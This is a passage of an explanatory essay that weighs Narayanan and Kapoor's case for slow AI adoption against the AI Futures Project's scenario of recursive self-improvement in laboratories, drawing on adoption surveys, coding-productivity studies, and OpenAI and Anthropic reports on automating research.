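Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption and diffusion through the economy. Benchmarks can track progress in methods, but people and organisations set the pace of adoption and diffusion. They compare AI to electricity, which brought little benefit in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after the first central power station, because factories gained most only when owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around electric motors.

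Narayanan and Kapoor also stress the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it. A 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they point out that this amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be even slower where errors are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the illness.

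The deployment evidence of 2026 fits this view well. The Census share is growing by a few points every half-year, most users apply AI to a few functions, and the gains in code shrink before they reach users. The older and newer code projects studied by He and colleagues look much like old and new factories during electrification. But some change has been faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers in a METR trial were slower with AI. A year later, developers in He and colleagues' company were producing around one and a half times as much as before.

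The opposing argument does not depend on fast diffusion. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, set it out in the scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Its fictional company uses its best model to speed up its own research. The model makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, which brings a better model sooner, and the company keeps a later one in-house. This loop would continue even if hospitals and factories ignored AI entirely, because the company uses its own models. The end point is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little human help.

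Laboratories can also meet the adoption condition easily. Researchers seldom lose much more from a failed experiment than the time to run it again, which puts them close to the row of the table with an 18% threshold. They are expert users, face no outside regulator for most of their work, and get new models first. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at its public prices, which is more in two days than the average developer in He and colleagues' company spent on Claude Code in a month. Agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

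In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the claim rested on the company's own metrics. In OpenAI's data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

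None of these figures measures research progress directly. In the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored by April 2026, yet the preferred estimate of the gain in output was 46%. Anthropic's 80% is compatible with a similar gain or a much larger one. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers' record number of experiments coincided with a large increase in computing power. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and high-level planning was still a tiny share of its agents' output.

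The disagreement is therefore partly about the ceiling in Demirer and colleagues' model. If people must always choose the research direction and judge the results, and nothing else can substitute for them, then even unlimited code and experiments raise output by only a limited amount. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over those stages too, one after another, which would remove a ceiling that depends on human effort. Computing power could still impose a limit. The elasticity of 0.25 comes from ordinary software on GitHub up to early 2026, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI research.

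Both sides could be right about the subjects they emphasise, because AI use in ordinary firms could keep growing by six or seven points a year while a few laboratories speed up. The frontier curve would then bend upwards before the Census survey showed anything unusual. The best early evidence would be a rise in research output that computing power and staff numbers can't explain. Only the laboratories have the data to check for this, and OpenAI has proposed that the law require it and other developers to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.
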